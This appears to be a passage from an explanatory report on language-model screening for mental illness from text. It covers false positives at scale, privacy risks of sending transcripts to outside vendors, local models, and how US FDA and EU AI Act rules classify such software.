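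If a platform ran the text screen on a million users with the same prevalence as in the earlier example, it would wrongly flag about 170,000 people. It could not offer most of them a clinical assessment, and employers or insurers might want records of the flags. People who learned of the scanning might also stop writing openly about their mood, so they would lose support and the model would have less information. A platform could avoid many of these problems by inviting people to take part, as researchers did when they linked Facebook posts to medical records.

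Consent to treatment also doesn't automatically cover sending a transcript to an outside company. Removing names gives limited protection, because details such as a rare illness, a job and a family death may together be enough to identify the patient. Hospitals can avoid the transfer by running a model on their own computers. Ling and Chorney, whose small local models did poorly, suggest that published results are probably too optimistic because they rely on commercial models. Moon and colleagues' fine-tuned Phi-4, also a local model, is a more encouraging example. Local processing still requires secure storage and limits on who can see the results.

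In both the United States and the European Union, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, counts software intended to diagnose a disease as a medical device. It exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for the advice themselves. A program that quotes the patient's words as evidence for each symptom is more likely to qualify than a classifier that turns 3,072 uninterpretable numbers into a probability. Screening software that reports directly to patients doesn't qualify.

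The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, which is usually the case for diagnostic software. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Legislators and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have continued to revise these rules and the guidance on them, so a developer has to check the version in force. Neither device clearance nor a high-risk classification shows whether screening with the product benefits patients.
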